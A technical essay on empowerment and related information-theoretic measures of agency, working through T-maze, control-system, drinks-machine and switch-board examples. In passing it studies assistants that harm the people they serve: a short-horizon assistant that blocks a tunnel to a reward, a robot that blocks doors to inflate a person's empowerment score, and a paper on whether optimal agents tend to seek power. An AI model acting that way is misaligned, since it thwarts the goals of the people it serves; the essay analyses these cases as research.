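| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.20 bits |
| 2 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.64 bits |
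| 3 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 0.30 bits |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | Under 0.01% | 0.06 bits |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% | Under 0.001% | 0.001 bits |

Potential empowerment is 1.585 bits in every row.

When actual empowerment is measured in nats, its slope with respect to preference strength b is −b times the variance of the utility the agent obtains. This variance is positive for every finite b because each of the three outcomes keeps some probability. The score therefore falls as b increases from 0, but never reaches zero.

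The number b combines how much the agent cares about the outcomes with how consistently it acts on its preferences. For example, Heins gives the agent log preferences of 3 for the reward and −3 for the loss. With γ at 1 and arms that always give the outcome the sign indicates, these preferences give b = 3 and a score of 0.30 bits. Utilities of 1 and −1 with γ at 3 would give the same probabilities and score. A low score can therefore mean that an agent has strong preferences, or that it has mild preferences and makes few mistakes.

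### The exact zero needs a noiseless policy

Wilson and colleagues' "always" is therefore true only of an agent that never deviates from its best action, though simulations often use such agents. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), which introduced a form of active inference in which agents anticipate their own future beliefs, runs its maze simulations as deterministic versions of optimal behaviour. Nuijten and colleagues use a softmax to calculate a probability for every plan, then have the agent take the most probable action. If their agent sampled from these probabilities instead, its actual empowerment could be above zero, even with the same beliefs and preferences. A score of exactly zero can thus result from the program's final step, which turns probabilities into an action.

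For very strong preferences this hardly matters. At b = 10, the agent fails to choose the cheese about once in 22,000 decisions, and few researchers would care about the difference between 0.001 bits and zero. It matters more for moderate preferences. At b = 1, the agent chooses cheese about two-thirds of the time, so it clearly has a preference, but its actual empowerment is still about three-quarters of the maximum. Wilson and colleagues' remark is best understood as describing the limit of very strong preferences, not every agent that prefers cheese.

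### The agent that chooses at random

A more serious problem is that the agent's actual empowerment falls as it gets better at getting what it wants. The agent with the highest score, in the top row of the table, doesn't care what happens to it. It gets the cheese a third of the time and a shock a third of the time, and a machine that chose its actions by rolling a die would score the same.

The score also doesn't depend on which outcome the agent prefers. An agent that liked shocks and disliked cheese, with a preference strength of 3, would choose the shock 95% of the time. Its actual empowerment would be 0.30 bits, the same as that of the agent that likes cheese.

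Choosing evenly does not give the highest score everywhere in the maze. At the start, Left and Right count as a single option, so an agent that chooses evenly among the three actions goes to the cue only a third of the time and scores 0.92 bits. With preferences of 1, 0 and −1 and γ at 1, an active inference agent is twice as likely to choose Cue as to choose either arm, because the cue provides 1 bit of information. It goes to the cue half the time and scores 1 bit, the full capacity. An agent scores highest when its choices match the distribution that achieves the capacity, whatever the reason for the match. At the cue, an indifferent agent's choices happen to match that distribution.

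This is reasonable behaviour for a measure of information flow. Potential empowerment avoids the problem because the maximising distribution is used only to score the state, which doesn't imply that the agent should act at random there.

The objection is stronger against actual empowerment as a measure of agency, because the measure conflicts with Wilson and colleagues' own definition. They require an agent's actions to be grounded in its beliefs and desires, and to follow rationally from its understanding of the world. The agent that reads the sign, works out where the cheese is and goes to get it meets both requirements but scores zero, while the die-rolling machine meets neither and scores 1.585 bits at the cue.

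## Causal influence without variation in action

A defender of actual empowerment could accept the maze agent's score and conclude that a strong enough preference removes agency altogether. The argument has three premises:

1. An agent's agency is the influence it exerts.
2. The influence it exerts is the mutual information between its actions and their outcomes under its own policy.
3. A strong enough preference makes the agent always take the same action, so this mutual information is zero.

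Together they imply that the cheese-loving agent has zero agency, so anyone who rejects this conclusion must reject at least one premise.

### Agency, influence and information

Premise 3 is true of an agent that never errs and has a single best action in each situation. But its action is certain only once it has read the sign. Over many runs, the agent goes left about as often as right.

Premise 1 is too strong, since a volcano exerts great influence but is not an agent. Abel and colleagues also require an agent to respond to what it observes, and Wilson and colleagues require that an observer can explain its actions by the mental states that caused them. However, the argument needs only the weaker premise that every agent exerts some influence. Wilson and colleagues seem to accept this when they describe agency as the ability to "initiate and direct events".

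The dispute is therefore about premise 2, and there is a good argument for it. A telegraph operator who sends the letter A every second, whatever the news, tells the receiver nothing, however good the line is. Similarly, someone who knows the maze agent's policy and has seen the sign learns nothing from watching it turn right. On this view, potential empowerment describes the channel available to the agent, and actual empowerment describes how the agent uses it.

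Premise 2 also has the practical advantage that a researcher can estimate the score from a record of behaviour. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) points out that records alone cannot reveal the effects of combinations of causes that never occur, even to someone who knows which variables cause which. The paper assumes that these effects are known. A measure that takes account of the shock the agent always avoids needs an experiment or a model of the maze.

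There are good reasons to think that a fixed action carries no information, but Premise 2 also requires that such an action has no influence, which is doubtful. Suppose someone holds a door shut against a steady wind. Their push and the door's position are both constant, so the mutual information between them is zero, but the door would fly open if they let go.

### Observing and intervening

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, distinguish what someone can learn by watching a system from what they can learn by changing it. In one of their examples, two components each hold a 0 or a 1, and they start with opposite digits. In one version of the system, each component copies the other's digit at every step, while in another, each flips its own digit regardless of the other's. Both versions produce the same alternating sequence, so watching cannot distinguish them.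 If an experimenter changes one component's digit, the other component responds only in the version that copies.

Let p(o | do(a)) be the probability of outcome o when an experimenter sets the action to a, regardless of what the agent would have chosen. The outcome is causally independent of the action if this probability is the same for every a. When the maze agent has read a sign pointing right, the outcome depends causally on the action, because forcing the agent right produces cheese, forcing it left produces a shock, and forcing it to stay at the cue produces the sign again.

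The definition covers actions with zero probability, so it applies even though the agent never goes left on its own. Ay and Polani call this kind of dependence "unseen" or "unprobed".

They also define a quantity, information flow, that measures the strength of a causal effect in bits:

I(A → O) = Σₐ p(a) Σₒ p(o | do(a)) log2 [ p(o | do(a)) / Σₐ′ p(a′) p(o | do(a′)) ].

This flow is mutual information calculated with probabilities from intervention instead of observation, but it still weights each action by p(a), the probability that the agent takes it. At the cue, the agent always goes right, so that action has a weight of 1, the ratio inside the logarithm is 1, and the flow is zero.

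A defender of premise 2 could take this as support, since even a measure designed for causation gives the agent a value of zero. But Ay and Polani say the flow measures only the "visible" contribution of a causal effect. The flow is always zero when there is causal independence, but a flow of zero establishes causal independence only if every action has some chance of occurring.

The researcher can also choose different weights. Capdepuy lists three options: equal weights, the agent's own action probabilities, and the probabilities that achieve the channel's capacity. At the cue, equal weights and capacity-achieving weights both give 1.585 bits, while the agent's own probabilities give zero. The three actions have the same effects in each calculation, so the zero comes entirely from the weights.

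The defender might reply that a left turn the agent never makes is only a potential influence, and that premise 2 concerns influence the agent exerts. But the right turn the agent did make affected the outcome, even though anyone could have predicted that turn. The agent found cheese because it went right, and it would have received a shock if it had gone left.

### How good control hides influence

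Influence can be hard to see even when an agent's actions vary widely. In an example by the economist Nick Rowe, reproduced in Washington Monthly, a driver presses the accelerator harder when going uphill and eases off when going downhill. If the driver does this well, the speed stays constant, so it doesn't correlate with the pedal or the hills. Someone who saw only records of the pedal and the speed might conclude that the pedal was disconnected.

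Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated several control systems, which are devices that hold some quantity near a target value despite outside disturbances. A car's cruise control is one example. In the simplest simulation, the controlled quantity P is the sum of the controller's output O and a disturbance D, and the controller changes its output in proportion to the error:

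P = O + D, and the rate of change of O is k(R − P),

where R is the target and k sets how quickly the controller reacts. In a car, P corresponds to the speed, O to the effect of the pedal and D to the effect of the hills. Kennaway held the target constant, varied the disturbance at random, and ran the simulation for 1,000 seconds.

| Pair of variables | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
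| Pedal and speed | Yes | 0.002 |
| Hills and speed | Yes | 0.043 |
| Pedal and hills | No, only through the speed | −0.999 |

Correlations below about 0.05 are indistinguishable from zero in these simulations. The pairs with a direct causal link therefore appear unrelated, while the pair without one is almost perfectly correlated. For normally distributed variables, a correlation of 0.002 corresponds to about three millionths of a bit of mutual information.

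An experimenter could measure the controller's effect by freezing its output. The disturbance would then pass straight through to the controlled quantity. It had varied about 23 times as much as the error that remained under control, so the deviations would be about 23 times as large.

A better record would reveal some of this influence. In the simulation, the error determines how fast the output changes, so readings of the output taken in quick succession would show the connection. Kennaway demonstrates with a simple electrical circuit that this information disappears if the readings are too far apart. Recording the disturbances also helps, but only if the record is nearly complete. The sum of the output and the whole disturbance has a correlation of exactly 1 with the controlled quantity. When Kennaway left a tenth of the disturbance's variance unmeasured, this correlation fell to 0.13.

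In a section of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) that *Regulation In Biological Systems* (2019) reproduces, the cyberneticist Ross Ashby treated this disappearance of information as the purpose of regulation. A perfect thermostat would hold the temperature at the desired level whatever the weather, and so would block the flow of variety from the disturbance to the temperature. For example, a buyer could compare two water baths by exposing both to similar disturbances for a day. The better bath is the one whose temperature record contains less information about the disturbances.

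Ashby also argued that a regulator can remove variety from an outcome only if its own actions have enough variety. A driver who keeps the pedal still cannot hold a steady speed on hills. A good regulator therefore varies its actions with the disturbance so that the outcome stays the same, as the maze agent does over many runs.

### Which way the information runs in the maze

The agent's second move varies with the sign, but the outcome is always cheese. The outcome therefore has no entropy, so the mutual information between the second move and its outcome is zero bits.

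One of Ay and Polani's examples has the same structure as the maze. A coin toss sets two switches to the same position, and a third component reports whether the switches differ. It always reports that they match, so its report shares no information with the coin. But if an experimenter sets one switch by hand, the coin determines the report, and the information flow is 1 bit. In the maze, the coin toss decides where the cheese goes, and the cheese's position and the agent's move correspond to the two switches. They always match because the agent follows the sign.

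An experimenter could break this match by always putting the cheese in the right arm after the sign has appeared. The agent would still follow the sign, so it would find cheese in half the runs and get a shock in the other half. Its move would now share 1 bit of information with the outcome, even though neither its policy nor the effect of entering the arm with the cheese would have changed.

This works only if the experimenter knows where the cheese is. If they moved it at random and kept no record, going left and going right would each lead to cheese half the time, and the mutual information would be zero again. Capdepuy gives an equivalent example in which an action has 0 bits of visible effect when the state of the environment is unknown and 1 bit when it is known.

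A different error arises if a researcher treats the whole run as a single block. The agent's moves are either "cue, left" or "cue, right", and its observations are either "left sign, cheese" or "right sign, cheese". Each sequence of moves goes with one sequence of observations, so the two sequences share 1 bit. The sign determined the second move, and the agent had no effect on which way the sign pointed, so it would be wrong to count this bit as the agent's influence over its observations.

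Directed information avoids this error by respecting the order of events. For n steps, in each of which the agent acts and then observes,

I(A → O) = Σᵢ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁).

Each term measures how much the actions so far reduce the uncertainty about the current observation once the earlier observations are known. In the maze, the term for the first step is zero because the agent always goes to the cue, and the term for the second step is zero because the outcome is always cheese.

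The corresponding sum for the other direction measures how much past observations reduce the uncertainty about each action. In the maze, this sum is 1 bit, which flows from the sign to the second move. The two sums add up to the 1 bit that the blocks share, as the conservation law requires.

The same calculation gives different results for agents that also visit the cue first but then follow a different rule. In the table, the noisy agent has the preference strength of 3 used earlier, and the agent that picks evenly does so among all three actions.

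| Rule for the second move | Actions to observations | Observations to actions | Undirected total | Runs ending in cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the sign | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| Follow the sign, with noise | 0.30 bits | 0.93 bits | 1.23 bits | 95% |
| Pick evenly | 1.585 bits | 0 | 1.585 bits | 33% |
| Always go right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The agent that follows the sign and the agent that always goes right both have zero actual empowerment. They differ in the flow from observations to actions, because only the first agent uses what it reads.

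### Plasticity and its relation to empowerment

This flow from observations to actions is the agent's plasticity. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) defines it in full alongside empowerment. Plasticity is the maximum of I(O → A) over a set of environments for one agent, whereas empowerment is a maximum over a set of agents in one environment. Plasticity is above zero exactly when observations influence the agent's actions at some step. A deterministic agent can therefore have plasticity, though it can never have actual empowerment.

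Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. This symmetry holds because the agent's actions are the environment's inputs and the environment's outputs are the agent's observations. For example, if two poker players are each other's environment, one player's empowerment is the other's plasticity.

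They also prove an upper limit on the sum of an agent's plasticity and its actual empowerment over the same period. The limit depends on the length of the period and the number of possible actions and observations. The second move in the maze shows why. It has three possible actions, so its entropy is at most 1.585 bits. Whatever entropy the sign explains counts towards plasticity, and only the rest can count towards actual empowerment. The perfect sign-follower's second move has 1 bit of entropy, all of which the sign explains.

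Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end of the row, the lever does nothing and a coin toss sets the light, so the mouse can respond to the light but not control it. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing from the light. An agent with little of both quantities can gain one without losing the other, so the limit doesn't force a trade-off on every agent.

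In 2026, Abel and colleagues presented two small experiments that show how these scores respond to an agent's behaviour. The agents learned by trial and error which of two options paid out more often. Plasticity fell as the researchers made the agents' choices more random, and reached zero when the choices were completely random. In the other experiment, agents that began with pessimistic estimates of the payouts stuck to one option and had lower empowerment than optimistic agents, which tried both. The pessimistic agents had the same options but didn't use them all, so they scored low for the same reason the maze agent scored zero.

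Abel was cautious about treating directed information as a measure of causation, because the two can differ when a calculation conditions on the past. In the maze where an experimenter always moves the cheese to the right arm, for example, the agent's move decides whether it gets cheese or a shock, but the sign already predicts both the move and the outcome. Once the calculation takes the sign into account, the directed information from actions to observations is still zero. Directed information therefore corrects premise 2 about the direction of influence, but it is still zero unless the agent's actions vary in ways that earlier observations don't explain.

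Plasticity has a similar weakness, since it requires variation in the observations. If the cheese were in the right arm in every run and the sign always pointed right, the sign-follower would always go right. Its plasticity in that maze would be zero, like that of an agent that ignores the sign, even though the sign-follower would have gone left if the sign had pointed left. The researcher can partly remedy this by including other environments in the set, which the definition allows. Adding a maze where the cheese is always in the left arm would change nothing, since the sign never varies there either. But adding the original maze, where the cheese's position is random, would bring the sign-follower's plasticity back to 1 bit and leave the other agent's at zero.

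## Options the agent does not care about

Potential empowerment leaves out preferences, so it includes options that the agent has no interest in. The maze agent's 1.585 bits at the cue come from three outcomes, one of which is an electric shock.

### The case for ignoring preferences

Salge and colleagues ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say that it is, even if they have no bottle to open and haven't thought about how a corkscrew might affect their lives. Most people would also rather be rich than poor, or free than in prison. Salge and colleagues suggest that these judgements have to do with being prepared, and that empowerment can measure preparedness. Their "AI Empowerment Hypothesis" is that an agent that seeks empowerment will behave in ways that help with a range of goals, without being given any of them. They list successes such as pole balancing, but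 don't regard the evidence as conclusive.

A simulation by Ji and colleagues resembles the corkscrew case. An agent on a grid can pick up a key to locked areas. A policy that maximises potential empowerment fetches the key and then goes to the middle of the room, although the agent has nothing in particular to do in the locked areas.

Preferences are also hard to learn. In the blog post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jake Cannell argues that an AI system that serves people doesn't need a detailed model of human values. It could instead increase people's empowerment, because wealth, health and knowledge help with nearly any goal. Cannell expects the values that differ most from the aim of empowerment to be the most likely to change, so a system that got them wrong or fixed them permanently could do great harm.

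The post describes an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an artificial assistant tried to keep as many states as possible within another agent's reach, without knowing that agent's rewards. The assistant opened a door for the other agent. It also moved aside to let the agent into a tunnel with a large reward at the end, but only if it planned far enough ahead. When it planned over a shorter period, it kept the agent from the reward by blocking the entrance, because an agent inside a tunnel has few options.

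### A guarantee for unknown rewards

Ji and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis. Suppose an agent in state s₀ has a set of skills, and only then learns its reward function, which assigns a number r(s) to each state s. It chooses the skill with the highest expected reward. Its average result over all the reward functions it might have received is

J(s₀) = E over r of [ max over z of Σₛ p(s | s₀, z) r(s) ],

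where p(s | s₀, z) is the probability that the agent will be in state s at a random future time if it uses skill z. In the simplest case, the rewards of different states are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a variance equal to the number of states. No state is more likely than any other to be a good one. An agent with only one skill has J = 0, because good and bad rewards cancel out on average.

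Ji and colleagues show that, for any set of skills in a world with finitely many states,

J(s₀) ≥ I(Z; S₊ | s₀) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8.

The mutual information here is in nats, and c√(2π) is about 2, so each bit guarantees an average reward of at least 0.34. The guarantee covers the skills that achieve potential empowerment, so it also applies to that score.

The proof has two steps. First, mutual information can be large only if the skills lead to clearly different states. Second, if a skill's results differ from the average of all the skills, random rewards will sometimes favour that skill and sometimes the average, so an agent that can choose between them benefits either way.

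For example, suppose a customer has never tasted coffee or tea, and their enjoyment of each will be a random number with mean 0 and variance 2. If the machine is jammed and pours only tea, their average enjoyment is 0. If it works, they can choose whichever drink they turn out to prefer, and their average enjoyment is 0.80. The working machine provides 1 bit of empowerment, so the theorem guarantees an average enjoyment of at least 0.34. In simulations, Ji and colleagues find that the guarantee is closer to the true value when the agent has firm control over a few outcomes, and further from it when there are many outcomes.

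A minimum doesn't show that the state with more empowerment is better to be in. Ji and colleagues give a counterexample in which an agent can reach either of two states reliably, or any of three states less reliably. To illustrate, suppose one drinks machine offers coffee and tea and always pours the drink the customer chose. Another also offers chocolate, but 15% of the time it pours one of the two drinks the customer didn't choose. Enjoyment of each drink has mean 0 and variance 3.

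| Machine | Potential empowerment | Average enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Two drinks, no errors | 1 bit | 0.98 |
| Three drinks, 15% errors | 0.83 bits | 1.14 |

A customer who doesn't yet know their own tastes should choose the less reliable machine, even though its score is lower. Errors sharply reduce mutual information, but they hurt this customer less than not having a third drink would.

### Rewards that favour some states

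The guarantee also depends on the assumption that rewards vary equally in every direction. When Ji and colleagues drop this assumption, the lower limit becomes

√λ · I(Z; S₊ | s₀) / (c√(2π)),

where λ is the variance of the rewards in whichever direction they vary least. If there is some difference between states that never affects the agent's reward, λ is zero and the guarantee disappears.

The benefit of being able to choose can also disappear. Suppose a machine pours only tea, but offers a choice of 1,024 cup colours. Its potential empowerment is 10 bits, but a customer who doesn't care about colour gains nothing from the choice. Ji and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any number of options, so potential empowerment can be arbitrarily large while the benefit is exactly zero, even if the total variance of the rewards is fixed.

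A similar problem arises in continuous worlds, where nearby states usually have similar rewards. Suppose a thermostat has 1,024 settings between 20.0 and 20.1 degrees, and the room reaches exactly the temperature selected. Potential empowerment over the temperature is again 10 bits. If a person's comfort changes by at most one point per degree, the best and worst settings differ by at most a tenth of a point in comfort. Dividing the same range into finer settings would raise empowerment without limit, but the difference in comfort would still be at most a tenth of a point.

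One response is to add random noise to the simulation, as Jung and colleagues do. If the temperature varied randomly by a few tenths of a degree, the settings would be almost indistinguishable and the score would fall close to zero. But if the noise were only a millionth of a degree, nearly all of the 10 bits would remain. To choose a sensible amount of noise, the researcher has to decide which temperature differences matter to the person, so the score depends on a judgement about that person's preferences.

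Ji and colleagues call their results a "partial answer" to the hypothesis. Empowerment guarantees some benefit when the world has finitely many states and nobody knows which of them will be good, but it guarantees much less once something is known about what the agent wants. Salge and colleagues had already acknowledged that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal in a state with low empowerment.

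### The board of useless switches

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which a person's score is higher when they can achieve nothing they want. The person stands in a hub that leads to four rooms and wants to enter one of them. A board beside the person has seven switches that do nothing except change position. At each step the person can try to enter a room, flip a switch or wait. A robot that doesn't know which room the person wants decides whether the switches or the doors will work.

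The person can't enter any of the rooms. If the switches work, each step has eight distinguishable results, since the person can flip any one of the seven switches or leave the board as it is. Over three steps there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, so potential empowerment is log2 512 = 9 bits.

If the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, and must then stay there. They can also remain in the hub throughout. This makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. The person can now be certain of reaching whichever room they want.

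Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories, including the order and timing of the person's actions. The original definition of empowerment over several steps counts only the final state, but the switches still score higher under it. In three steps, the person can flip any set of up to three switches, which gives 64 final positions of the board, while the doors lead to only five final states.

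| What works | Score from histories | Score from final states | Goals within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9 bits | 6 bits | 0 of 4 |
| Doors | 3.70 bits | 2.32 bits | 4 of 4 |

A robot that tried to maximise the person's empowerment would turn on the switches and block the doors. Two switches would be enough, since they allow 27 histories, or 4.75 bits. With more switches or more steps, the gap between the scores grows without limit.

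The example is artificial, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that the imbalance behind it is common, because human goals are less detailed than the world. People care whether a room is clean but not where each speck of dust lies. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* mentions two everyday equivalents of the board: a mirror and a computer command that repeats whatever the user types. Both give the user a great deal of control over what they observe. The post recommends measuring influence over the state of the world instead of over observations, but this would not help with the board, because the positions of its switches are part of the state.

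A defender of potential empowerment can reply that 9 bits is the right answer, because the person determines which of 512 histories occurs and a measure of control should reflect that. This is a good defence of the calculation, but anyone who uses it gives up the claim that a high score shows that someone can get what they want. Anyone who can reliably attain any of four separate goals must have at least 2 bits of empowerment, so this ability requires some empowerment, but no amount of empowerment guarantees it.

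The defence also does little to support empowerment as a measure of agency. Wilson and colleagues require an agent's actions to be grounded in its beliefs and desires. The person in the hub wants to enter a room, and none of the 512 histories serves that desire.

### Counting only the outcomes that matter

One repair is to ignore the parts of an outcome that the agent has no preferences about. If V is the part it does have preferences about, the restricted score is

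E_V = max over p(a) of I(A; V).

This quantity cannot exceed ordinary potential empowerment, since discarding part of an observation can't add information. In the hub, V is the room the person ends up in. The switches then score zero and the doors score 2.32 bits, so the robot would open the doors.

Wilson and colleagues proposed this restriction because of the standard T-maze in pymdp, a software library for active inference. Each of the maze's 24 possible observations includes the agent's position, so the agent's score is already at the maximum before it reads the sign.

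The restricted score counts only the reward, which is cheese, a shock or nothing. Before the agent reads the sign, either arm is equally likely to give cheese or a shock, and the other two positions give nothing. The agent therefore has two distinguishable options, or 1 bit. After reading the sign, it can choose between cheese, a shock and nothing, and its score rises to 1.585 bits. If the arms match the sign only 98% of the time, as in Heins's version, the score rises to 1.49 bits. Counting only the reward therefore restores the increase from exploration that counting all observations had hidden.

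Wilson and colleagues suggest restricting information gain in the same way, so that an agent explores only the things it wants to obtain or avoid. This could make the agent behave badly in the same maze. The reward at the cue is always "nothing", so visiting it would provide no information under this measure, while entering an arm would still provide 0.86 bits in Heins's version. An agent that planned only one step ahead would therefore go straight to an arm and get a shock about half the time. It doesn't care which way the sign points, but it needs the sign to find the cheese. A restricted measure can easily leave out things that matter only as a means to something else, unless the agent or the researcher looks far enough ahead.

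### Goal-directed empowerment

Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, leave the outcomes alone and restrict the distributions over actions. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it carries out the sequence of actions a from state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The goal-directed empowerment of the state is

E_q(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S after h steps), where the average of Q(s, a) must be at least q.

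The number q is the minimum performance required. If q is low enough, the result is ordinary potential empowerment. As q rises, the maximum is restricted to distributions that make high-reward sequences more likely.

The maze agent at the cue is an example of this. Cheese, the sign and the shock have utilities of 1, 0 and −1, as before, and we look one step ahead.

| Minimum average utility | Goal-directed empowerment |
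|---|---|
| 0 | 1.585 bits |
| 0.58 | About 1.2 bits |
| 0.95 | About 0.3 bits |
| 1 | 0 |

These scores match the actual empowerment of softmax agents with preference strengths of 0, 1 and 3, and of an agent that never errs, because a softmax policy is the most random policy that achieves a given average utility. But actual empowerment measures how much the agent's behaviour varies, while goal-directed empowerment measures how much it could vary and still meet the standard. A goal-directed score of zero here means that only one outcome is good enough.

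Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, similarly describes active inference as empowerment constrained by "risk", the difference between the outcomes an agent predicts and those it prefers. In the version Kiefer discusses, the agent also keeps its choice of policy as random as this constraint allows. An agent with a prior of 0.9 for coffee and 0.1 for tea would therefore choose coffee 90% of the time at a working drinks machine, which gives it 0.47 bits of actual empowerment.

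Catenacci Volpi and Polani tested their measure on a 9-by-9 grid in which the agent loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. Moves go in the intended direction 80% of the time and slip sideways otherwise. With no weight on reaching the goal, the agent's two-step empowerment averaged 1.93 bits across the grid. The average fell towards zero as the researchers increased that weight. Even at a very high weight, the agent kept about 0.4 bits in four cells, because more than one sequence of moves from those cells was a good enough way to reach the goal.

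Catenacci Volpi and Polani also used the measure to guide an agent whose route to the goal led through a narrow tunnel. With a low weight on the goal, the agent stopped at the tunnel's entrance. With a slightly higher weight it stopped one cell inside, and with a much higher weight it reached the goal. They compare the agent that stops to one that is not fully convinced its current goal is the real one, and so waits where it could still pursue another.

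The researchers tested whether this caution helps by moving the goal to a random place after five to eight steps. They compared an agent that took the shortest route, through a tunnel, with a cautious agent that took a longer route through more empowered cells. Over 10,000 simulations, the cautious agent did no worse after the change, and possibly slightly better. This is weak support for keeping options open, because the goal moved in every trial, and the longer route would only have added steps if the goal had stayed in place.

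Goal-directed empowerment doesn't solve the problem of the useless switches. Suppose the person in the hub wants to enter the first room, and the task ends after three steps. If only the switches work, every sequence of actions is equally bad, so changing the weight on the goal makes no difference and the score stays at 6 bits. If the doors work and the weight is high, the person goes straight to the first room, and the score is zero. The switches therefore outscore the doors by even more than they do under ordinary empowerment. Requiring a fixed standard, such as entering the room with certainty, would at least reveal the problem, because no distribution over actions could meet it while the doors were blocked.

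### The cost of deciding what matters

Restricting the outcomes solves the problem of the switches, but someone has to decide which outcomes matter. In pymdp this is easy, because the designer has already separated the reward from the position and the sign. But if a drinks machine recorded "coffee in a red cup" as a single outcome, the designer would have no separate colour to leave out.

A researcher could instead treat outcomes as the same whenever the agent is indifferent between them. Cup colours would then no longer count, but neither would the choice between coffee and tea for a customer who likes them equally. That customer would score zero at a working machine, just as at a jammed one. Knowing how an agent ranks outcomes is therefore not enough to identify the differences it cares about. Economic theorists have a similar disagreement about whether to count options or weigh them by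 their value.

The restricted score also misses preferences that the agent acquires later. Suppose a customer who doesn't care about cup colour discovers that the blue cups leak. If the red cups had run out the week before, a score that left out colour would not have changed, and an assistant guided by that score would have had no reason to order more red ones. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that their own results would similarly change with a different set of candidate goals.

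Ignoring preferences is safer when little is known about them, and restricting the outcomes is better when preferences are well known and unlikely to change. A middle course is also possible, because Ji and colleagues define the average reward J for any distribution over reward functions. Suppose one machine offers two drinks in the same cup, and another offers the same drink in two colours of cup. The customer probably doesn't care much about colour but might, so rewards for the colours have a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 1 for the drinks.

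| Measure | Choice of two drinks | Choice of two colours |
|---|---|---|
| Potential empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Restricted to drinks | 1 bit | 0 |
| Average reward, J | 0.56 | 0.056 |

The researcher still has to judge what the customer prefers, but can now express doubt about that judgement. A choice that will probably never matter gets a low value instead of none, and the value can rise if the customer starts to complain about the cups.

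## Measures based on the goals an agent could pursue

Like the average reward J, several other measures score an agent by how well it could do under many different goals. They vary the agent's goal while holding its body, surroundings and competence fixed.

### POWER, an average over reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask whether highly capable agents would tend to seek power whatever their objectives. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, a standard philosophical account, and measure it with a quantity they call POWER.

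A reward function R gives each state a reward. Let V(s, R) be the largest total reward an agent could expect from state s onwards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. Then

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E over R of [ V(s, R) − R(s) ].

The formula subtracts the reward for s itself because the agent does not control where it starts. The factor in front converts the total into an average reward per step.

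For example, suppose each room in a building has a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A room with no exit has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can stay where it is or move to another room and stay there, POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. If the other room always sends the agent straight back, the agent can collect that room's reward only every other step, and POWER is 0.61 when γ is 0.5.

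If the cheese, the sign and the shock have random rewards of the same kind, a maze agent that has read the sign can choose whichever outcome has the highest reward. Its POWER is then 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws. In an arm, its POWER is 1/2. POWER is therefore close to J, except that J allows only a fixed set of skills and POWER allows any policy. The economist David Kreps used a related idea, uncertainty about one's future tastes, to explain why people value flexibility.

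A state's POWER depends on which reward functions the researcher includes. If the only one gives 1 for cheese and 0 for everything else, POWER is at its maximum of 1 both at the cue and in the arm with the cheese. Turner and colleagues point out that even a dead end has maximum POWER if the agent is rewarded only for being there. But they also prove that, for most distributions over reward functions, a state has at least as much POWER as another if it offers a copy of every option the agent has in the other.

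Having only one goal therefore doesn't lower POWER. An agent that is certain to get the one thing it wants has the highest possible score, although its actual empowerment is zero.

### Capability and individual power

POWER assumes that the agent pursues each reward function perfectly. Heitzig and Potham (2026) drop this assumption in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They want a measure that an AI system could use to protect people's power, so it has to allow for people's mistakes.

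In their framework, a goal g is a set of states that would satisfy the person, such as all the states in which the cup contains coffee. The person's capability for g in state s is

- C(s, g) = 1 if s satisfies g
- C(s, g) = 0 if the process has ended without satisfying g
- C(s, g) = γ × E[ C(next state, g) ] otherwise.

This is the probability that the person would attain g if they pursued it, reduced for delay. The expectation comes from a model of how the person would behave in pursuit of g, including their errors and their habits. Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals in a family:

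I(s) = log2 Σ over g of C(s, g)^ζ, with ζ > 1.

Someone who is certain to attain whichever of k separate goals they pursue has log2 k bits of individual power. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of requirements. For example, adding an unreachable goal must not change the score, and the scores for two unrelated situations must add up. They also require a preference for reliability, so that a choice between two certain outcomes gives more power than a choice between two coin tosses. This requirement forces ζ to be greater than 1.

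They recommend ζ = 2, mainly because of a symmetry. If a person can bring about any of k outcomes with certainty, individual power is log2 k. If chance picks the outcome, with each equally likely whatever the person does, individual power is (1 − ζ) log2 k. At ζ = 2 these scores are equal in size and opposite in sign. This symmetry isn't evidence about what power is, and the choice of ζ can change which situation scores higher. The table compares the machine that always pours one of two drinks correctly with the machine that offers three but makes errors 15% of the time.

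| Machine | Potential empowerment | Individual power, ζ = 1 | ζ = 2 | ζ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two drinks, no errors | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Three drinks, 15% errors | 0.83 bits | 1.35 bits | 1.12 bits | 0.88 bits |

A customer who didn't yet know their own tastes got more enjoyment on average from the less reliable machine. Individual power gives the same ranking until ζ reaches about 2.5.

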